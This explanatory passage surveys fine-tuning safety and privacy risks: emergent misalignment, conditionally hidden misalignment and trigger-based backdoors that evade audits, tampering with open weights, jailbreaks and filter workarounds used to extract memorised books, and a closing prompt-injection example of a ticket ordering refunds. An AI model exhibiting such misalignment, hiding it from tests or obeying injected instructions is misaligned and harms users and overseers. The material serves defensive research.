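In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Copies trained on secure code did not change in this way, and in the original tests neither did copies trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

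Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. On eight questions Betley's team had chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with bad advice (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer misaligned it, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. Training on the correct answers did not misalign it. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly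 rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that wrong answers in the fine-tuning data make a malicious character more likely to appear, including in other conversations.

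Results from later experiments conflict on how common this is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but insecure code had a consistent effect on only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where researchers mixed ordinary chat into the bad data, only one of six small models was clearly affected. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports that insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models tested, including the recent 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

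Model size does not reliably predict how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects, while models trained on good answers rarely misbehaved. Training on bad advice seems to cause broad misalignment more readily than training on insecure code.

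Few companies would deliberately train on such bad data. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment appeared in standard tests once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code samples were bad. A carefully prepared dataset should stay well below those levels, but a small dataset could reach them through a careless supplier or a poisoned batch.

### Adding safety examples

A developer can add harmful requests paired with suitable refusals to the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, the harmful-answer rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more did not keep helping, and the rate stayed far above the original 5.5%. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples produced a larger drop, from 91.8% to 23.0%.

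Choosing the examples well may matter more than adding many. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and got the best overall results from safety examples that an aligned and a misaligned model predict very differently. The drawback of adding examples is extra training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that if they make up a third of the final dataset, the developer trains on 50% more data.

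Mixing harmless data with harmful training data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even at 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

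Repairing a model afterwards with good data has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues needed about 120 examples of secure code to bring misalignment down to 0.1% on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations and still found misaligned answers when the prompt looked like code. The repair by Wang and colleagues may therefore have been less complete than it appeared.

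### Limiting how far the model moves

The simplest way to limit emergent misalignment is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model every five steps and looked for the last version without it. In five of the seven affected runs, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. Finding that version requires access to checkpoints and a safety test on each one. Schreiber and Goldstein had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they used a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

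SafeLoRA, a method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe, corrects a model's weights after fine-tuning. It treats the difference in weights between a base model and its safety-trained version as the direction of safety, and adjusts the parts of the fine-tuning change that depart too far from it. The method needs no extra data or training, but it needs the weights of both versions. Makers of open models often publish these, but customers of hosted models don't have access to them.

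Penalties that only discourage a harmful internal change can fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one that stopped working by the second pass through the data because training had produced the same behaviour another way. Blocking the change completely still worked after a second pass.

Developers can also penalise changes to the probabilities of the first few output tokens, where refusals are most vulnerable, and leave the rest of the answer unconstrained. This suits a model that writes long replies but works poorly for a classifier, because its whole answer may be one or two tokens long.

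If the damage is already done, adding a small multiple of a safety-related change back into the weights can undo some of it. *SafeTune* reports these results for the clinical assistant:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Medical questions answered correctly | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Repaired with Task Arithmetic | 72.0% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
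| Repaired with RESTA | 60.0% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |

On the second set of harmful requests, the model refused less often after the RESTA repair than before it. Results depend heavily on the strength of the repair. In a separate run, Task Arithmetic at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. Applying the repair takes seconds, so most of the effort goes into testing different strengths.

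### Screening, separate adapters and new tests

A good screen can remove openly harmful examples from a dataset. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 harmful requests, and the tools flagged 17%, 4% and 6% of them, whereas GPT-4 with a detailed rubric flagged them all. Because such tools look for harmful content, they cannot catch harmless examples that weaken a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several experiments in which 100 harmless examples did so severely. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead selects training examples in a way that controls their side effects.

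Checking that the answers in training data are correct is more useful for preventing emergent misalignment than searching for offensive text. Wang and colleagues advise developers to focus these checks on data used near the end of training. They also found an early warning sign in the model's internal activity. The component linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before their standard test detected anything. Monitoring this component requires access to the model's internal activity and a trained sparse autoencoder, so customers of hosted models can't do it.

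An adapter keeps the fine-tuned part separate. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common method, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r, which is the width shared by A and B, limits how complicated the change can be. If the developer keeps the adapter in its own file, removing it restores the original model exactly. The application can also use the adapter for questions about appliances and send everything else to the original model. That requires a component to sort the requests, and a user could disguise a harmful request as a question about an oven.

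An adapter does not protect the model from misalignment while the adapter is in use. Schreiber and Goldstein used adapters in their open models, and misalignment still appeared. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval found that misalignment increased steadily with adapter rank in Gemma3-4B, a model that reads both text and images. A small rank is a sensible starting point, but it can limit what the model learns.

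As with backdoors, developers have to repeat their tests on the version that will go to users. Gulati and Raval measured a misalignment score of 41.2 with text alone and 70.7 when the test included images, so the tests should cover every kind of input the product accepts. They should also cover every language it supports, and some of the prompts should resemble the fine-tuning data. The appliance shop, for example, would put harmful requests inside realistic support tickets. Developers can run these tests at every access level, because they need only prompts and answers.

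### When customers fine-tune a hosted model

Providers must also consider customers who want to remove the safeguards. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can change the model without seeing its weights.

The provider still controls most of the process. It can screen the uploaded data, fix the training settings, mix in its own safety examples and test the result before switching it on. While the model is in use, the provider can filter prompts and answers or shut the model down. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. Honest customers also benefit from these defences, and a small company may get better protection this way than by fine-tuning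 on its own.

None of these checks catches everything. In 2023, Qi and colleagues uploaded the harmful examples to OpenAI without setting off any visible alarm. They also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first. No screening tool flagged these examples, and the harmful-answer rate reached 87.3%. In a further test, they trained the model to give harmful answers mostly when a request contained a trigger. It gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger but only 4.2% of requests without it, a rate that might well pass an audit. Filters on the live model therefore matter, because they examine what the model writes, however it was trained.

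### Weights that cannot be recalled

A provider that publishes its weights gives up all of these controls. It can issue a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded, see how anyone uses them or make anyone keep a filter on. Any safeguard meant to last has to be in the weights, which anyone with a copy can change.

Hossain and colleagues tested such safeguards by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, trying 40 settings for each combination. They counted only results that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance under at least one kind of tampering.

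Published claims about hardened models call for caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in tests by other teams was several hundred. Attackers choose their own training settings, and a defence tuned against some settings can fail against others.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

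A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether this makes a more durable safeguard than teaching refusals. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list and kept the document if it found fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this check.
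2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and rejected the dangerous ones.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. All the models trained on the same total amount of text. The filtered ones did much worse on questions about threat-related biology but showed no decline in unrelated abilities.

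The filtered models resisted attempts to teach the missing knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

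Ten thousand steps is still not a large obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who already has such data would find the attack much easier.

Filtered models could still answer questions using a relevant passage in the prompt, so an attacker could supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic, perhaps because being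 rude or obedient takes no special knowledge.

A year later, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the explanation for the durability. It proved that the absence of information about the removed data cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers yet learn at different speeds. The researchers also rewrote the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in an equivalent form, and it then learned its new training material almost as well as the unfiltered model did.

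This weakens the case for filtering but does not overturn it. The comparison covered only 293 training updates. On questions kept out of the training, the rewritten model still scored lower, at 54.0% against 60.0%, though the difference is uncertain with only three runs each. Filtering does reduce what a model knows at release, but how much work it takes to restore that knowledge is now less clear than it seemed in 2025.

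### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards may not last, so a publisher needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not publish the weights of the modified model.

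Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, it was weaker than o3. OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model could provide meaningful help that would let novices create known threats, and it had judged o3 to be below that threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

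Testing gpt-oss after extra training is far better than counting how often the released version refuses. However, Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated any lead that gpt-oss had. The result also reflects the training methods and tools of August 2025. The weights remain available as these improve, and nobody can withdraw the model if a later test goes badly.

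The study also provides limited evidence on filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but the model did no worse in biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. Halving the data is much milder than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results are compatible.

Few publishers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other leading open model whose makers reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain how well safeguards for open weights work in practice. In November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommended treating worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before release. It also recommended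 testing what happens when others compress a model, merge it with another or edit it directly, because many downloaded copies will be changed in these ways.

If a company fine-tunes a small open model for customer support, publishing its version would add little to what an attacker can already download, so it doesn't need a study on OpenAI's scale. It should still check whether its own data taught the model anything dangerous that the original didn't know. If customers need only the model's answers and not its weights, the company can keep the weights private and offer the model as a service, which lets it correct mistakes later.

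## Training data that leaks through the model

A company that publishes a fine-tuned model also publishes any training data memorized in its weights. Keeping the weights private lowers the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, since someone who can only send prompts may still extract some of the text.

Memorisation means that a model's weights store particular training text, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a model can memorise text that nobody has managed to extract. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether the model trained on it. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with one disease, the answer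 alone could reveal a patient's diagnosis.

### What makes a model memorise

A model has room for only a small part of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 GB. The paper cites a real model of that size that was trained on around 7,000 GB of text.

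Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested what decides which text a model keeps. They inserted biographies, book passages and other texts into the training data up to 256 times each, choosing the number of copies at random. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Four things mattered:

- Repetition: with 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of it could get the missing details from an 8-billion-parameter model almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.
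- Model size: the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text.
- Corpus size: the same number of copies left a weaker trace among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion.
- Timing: 1-billion-parameter models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and kept more than usual of those that appeared only in the last quarter.

More clean data therefore dilutes memorised text, although Souly and colleagues found that it did not dilute a backdoor.

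Text with unusual words is easier to recognise as training data, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. But a model rarely reproduces text word for word if it occurs only once in a huge corpus. The worst case is an unusual string that occurs many times, such as a phone number in an email signature.

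Rewording records before training does not make them safe. Wei and colleagues trained one model on varied paraphrases of biographies and another on exact copies. When each biography appeared many times, an attacker who knew only a name extracted more from the 8-billion-parameter paraphrase model than from the exact-copy model.

### Extracting books from open and hosted models

Researchers often test extraction on published books, because they can check the output against the original. The usual test, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate the chance of success without sampling any text:

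p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Even if every token had a 90% chance, a 50-token passage would appear in full in 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). A much higher figure almost always means the model has memorised the passage.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 open models across the full length of 200 books. They counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books, but nearly all of *1984*. At a stricter threshold of one in two attempts, 43% of the first Harry Potter book was extractable, compared with 0.12% of the lesser-known novel *Sandman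 Slim*. A model with a low average can still have memorised a few texts, and a company that tests a random sample of its training data might miss them. The method found no unique text from books published after the models' training, which is good evidence that it wasn't counting lucky guesses.

Hosted models are harder to test because they answer as chatbots, refuse some requests and may have filters on their output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four of them. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Two models needed a jailbreak first. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

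| Model | Share of the book extracted | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they aren't a safety ranking. Most of the other experiments extracted 10% of a book or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but retrying later sometimes worked, so its low figure partly reflects refusals. All four models are now old, but the experiment still shows that a refusal or a filter can hide memorised text without removing it.

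Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised in earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three large models to expand plot summaries into full prose, two of them through their providers' fine-tuning services. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest exact passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which they must have memorised earlier.

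The paper's headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. The figure includes every match of five words or more across 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper objects that researchers normally require about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence, and that the summaries supplied many of the words. In 24 of the 243 tests, the measure put a model's memorisation at 20–51% of a book, although the model produced no passage of more than 20 words.

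Liu and colleagues break down their results by passage length, which allows a stricter count. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of that, or roughly 3% of the book, came from passages of more than 50 words. For *Coraline*, though, GPT-4o produced 68.9% of the text in such passages. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to consider that a customer may extract pretraining data, even when the customer's own examples look harmless.

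### Telling whether a record was in the training data

The simplest form of membership inference checks how well the model predicts a record, since models usually predict text from their training data better than other text. However, text that is easy to predict also scores well, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Stronger attacks correct for this by training many similar models, some with the record and some without, and comparing the target model's behaviour with theirs.

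Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test a strong attack. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When models made a single pass through a typical amount of data, the score stayed below 0.7 at every model size. It rose with repeated passes, in one test from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

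This attack would be very expensive against a large commercial model because the attacker would have to train many comparable ones. Cheaper attacks look even less promising. Morris and colleagues predict that the simple method does no better than chance on an average record once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say all contemporary models have done. Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared training text with text written after the model's cutoff date, so the attack may only have been telling old text from new.

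An attack that is poor at identifying training data on average can still expose some records. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were training data. The researchers could not extract any of them in practice. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Developers should therefore test for both membership inference and extraction, since a model that never outputs a patient's record might still reveal that the record was in its training data.

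### Whether small fine-tuning sets leak more

There is good reason to expect fine-tuned models to memorize their training data. Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset, and it comes last in training, when models retain the most. Morris and colleagues could extract every training sequence from models trained on very small datasets. If their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also held for adapters, which they did not test, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 4.5 MB, enough for 4,000 support tickets of 1,000 characters each.

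Results on fine-tuning are more mixed. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters were highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorisation. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used membership inference and found that larger models memorised more when fine-tuning changed their weights, but models of all sizes memorised little when it adjusted only the prompt.

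How much personal information a model leaks depends as much on the dataset as on the method. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports much less leakage from pathology records than from other data, and consistent differences between languages in financial documents. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters already leaked more personal details before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number.

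A small dataset is therefore more exposed in principle, but a developer can't tell from its size alone how much will leak, because repetition, the number of passes and the training method also affect the result. The appliance shop would have to measure leakage from its own model, asking each question several times. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites research in which repeated sampling recovered text that did not appear in the model's single most likely answer.

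### Measuring leakage with a planted string

A developer can measure memorisation by planting a random string, called a canary, in the training data. The test works like this:

1. Choose a format with a known number of possibilities, such as "The reference number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Pick one number at random and add the sentence to the training data, as often as a real secret might appear.
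3. Train the model as usual.
4. Calculate how likely the model considers each possible number, and rank them all from most to least likely.

The result is the canary's exposure, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible. A canary that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 20 bits, and an attacker could still find it by trying the model's top 1,000 guesses. Without any memorisation, the canary would probably rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

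Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so a developer can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If the canary ranks first in a sample of a million, that suggests an exposure of at least about 20 bits, but the sample is too small to show whether the true exposure is 30 bits.

A developer who holds the weights can always get the token probabilities that the canary test needs, but a hosted service may not provide them. Planting several canaries with different numbers of copies, such as one, four and 16, also shows how much deduplication would help. A low score is reassuring only for data like the canary, because the model may memorize random digits differently from a patient's history, which it can partly predict from ordinary medical knowledge.

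### Differential privacy

The tests above can only find leaks that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about one record. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record must hardly change the chance of producing any particular model. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) allows for cases in which the limit fails, and developers keep it tiny.

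If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's estimated odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 7.4:1, or a probability of about 88%, and one who starts at a probability of 1% can reach only about 7%. These limits hold even for an attacker with the weights and unlimited computing power, and real attacks may fall far short of them.

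The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Sampling: the program picks a random batch of B examples.
2. Per-example gradients: it computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, where ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clipping: it shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, so that no single example can move the weights very far.
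4. Noise: it adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by B and updates the weights.
5. Accounting: it works out the total ε and δ from the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

Steps 2 to 4 replace the usual gradient with:

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²)]

The last term is the noise, and σ sets its strength. Dividing by B spreads the noise over the whole batch, so private training works best with very large batches. A shop with 5,000 tickets can't form a batch of half a million examples, so it will probably lose more accuracy to the noise than a large laboratory would.

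### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training used 2,048 chips and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The table compares VaultGemma with a model of similar size trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, from 2019.

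| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training lowered the model's scores by about 20 points on each of the first two tests and by nearly 30 on trivia. Trivia scores may have fallen most because trivia depends on facts that appear in few documents, and private training limits what a model can learn from any one document. Noise also makes training less stable, according to Google's launch post, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links private training to made-up facts and cites earlier work in which private training lowered the quality of the language.

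Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma when it tested about a million training samples, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. But an outside test used a set of passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7% and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

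Both results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, which protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a passage occurs in five sequences, the guarantee for all five copies weakens to about ε = 10, which would let an attacker go from 50% to over 99.99% confidence that the passage was in the training data. The training program could also sample the same document up to seven times, and it split long documents across several sequences.

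A developer has to choose the unit before training:

- A sequence is the easiest to implement, but it protects neither long documents nor repeated text.
- A document covers everything in one file, though not a second copy of the file.
- A person covers everything that one individual contributed. The program has to group that person's records and clip their combined gradient, which usually means more noise for the same ε.

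For the shop, the natural unit would be a customer, since one customer may have written ten tickets. Even that unit would not fully protect someone whose address also appears in other people's tickets. A claim that a model is "differentially private" means little without the unit, ε and δ.

Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. The base model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and Google's report warns that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 of a library for private training, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) covers tuning, auditing and deploying private models in the cloud. Private training requires control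 of the training loop, so customers of a hosted model can use it only if the provider offers it.

### Removing data before training and filtering answers afterwards

A model can't leak data it wasn't trained on, and most companies can leave out a lot without losing accuracy. Leaving out unneeded data is called data minimisation. A shop training an assistant to answer complaints about broken kettles needs the complaints and good replies, but it can replace each customer's name, address and order number with placeholders such as [NAME]. Automatic tools miss some details, so somebody should also read a sample. Free text needs the most care, because a customer may mention an illness or a neighbour in passing.

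Deduplication reduces repetition, the strongest cause of memorisation. Removing identical tickets is a start, but much of the repetition in business data is inside documents. Each reply in an email thread may quote the whole conversation, and each message carries the same signature, so the shop would have to compare passages as well as whole tickets. Training with fewer passes through the data should also help, because the model sees every record again on each pass.

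Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. These steps help a team that pretrains its own model more than one that fine-tunes an existing model, because fine-tuning data all comes at the end of training. A fine-tuning team could put sensitive examples first and general ones last, but the *Hubble* experiments tested ordering only in pretraining.

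After training, developers can add output filters that look for known formats, such as card numbers and email addresses, or compare each answer with an index of the private documents. The comparison catches long copied passages but can miss a paraphrase or a single fact. Filters can also fail against someone who keeps trying. Gemini's service sometimes stopped returning text when it detected copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues got past this by changing their settings and requests.

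Whoever serves the model can filter its output, and a customer using a hosted model can add another filter in its own application. People who download the weights can run the model without either filter, so a company that publishes the weights has to rely on what it did before and during training. Removing a memorised record from finished weights is a separate task and less certain to work.

### Prompts and logs in hosted use

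A developer who only calls a hosted model has no training data to clean, but still needs to limit what they send and keep. Copies of a single prompt can end up in the provider's logs, an abuse-review queue, the developer's own logs and any outside monitoring service. If the provider trains on customers' prompts, the prompt may also end up in the weights of a later model. The memorisation risks described above then apply, and the developer has no control over them.

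Besides settling retention and training in the contract, the developer should find out who can read the prompts and whether the terms vary by plan. A provider's consumer chatbot and its API can have different settings, so an employee who pastes a contract into a personal account may get different terms from the company's.

Sending the provider less data is more reliable than a contract, because it doesn't depend on the provider. For a question about a late delivery, the application can send only the order's status and expected date from the customer's record. It can also replace identifiers with labels. A shop would send "CUSTOMER_1 asks about ORDER_1", keep the real values on its own server and put them back into the answer. Labels don't hide a person who can be identified from the rest of the message, such as "the only dentist in the village".

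The developer's own logs need the same care. Recording a retrieved document's ID instead of its text is often enough to investigate a fault, and deleting full conversations after a few weeks limits what a thief can take. Self-hosting keeps prompts away from a provider but leaves the developer solely responsible for securing the logs.

### Choosing between the weights and a separate store

As with the insurer's claims files, private facts about particular people usually belong in a document store, where the application can check permissions and the developer can correct or delete a single record. Fine-tuning is better kept for skills that every user may benefit from. The appliance shop could divide its data like this:

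| Data | Best place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and structure of good replies | Weights | Every customer may see it, and it seldom changes |
| Manuals and returns policy | Store | They are public, but they change |
| Orders and past tickets | Store with a permission check | Each customer may see only their own |
| Card numbers and passwords | Neither | The assistant doesn't need them |

Training on private data makes more sense when the skill the model needs depends on that data, for example when a hospital wants a model to read its doctors' shorthand. The hospital can remove names, train with differential privacy if the model is still accurate enough, and limit access to staff who are allowed to read the original notes.

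A data store protects its contents only if ordinary code enforces the permissions. The shop's application should take the customer's identity from the login session and fetch only that customer's orders. If the model could choose the customer number, a user might get someone else's orders by asking for them.

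## Prompt injection: training the model and designing the application

Permission checks decide which documents reach the model, but they don't stop instructions hidden in a permitted document. For example, someone could send the appliance shop a support ticket that ends with an instruction to refund their last ten purchases. The assistant has to read the ticket, and it may follow the instruction as if it came from the shop. This kind of attack ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list of risks.

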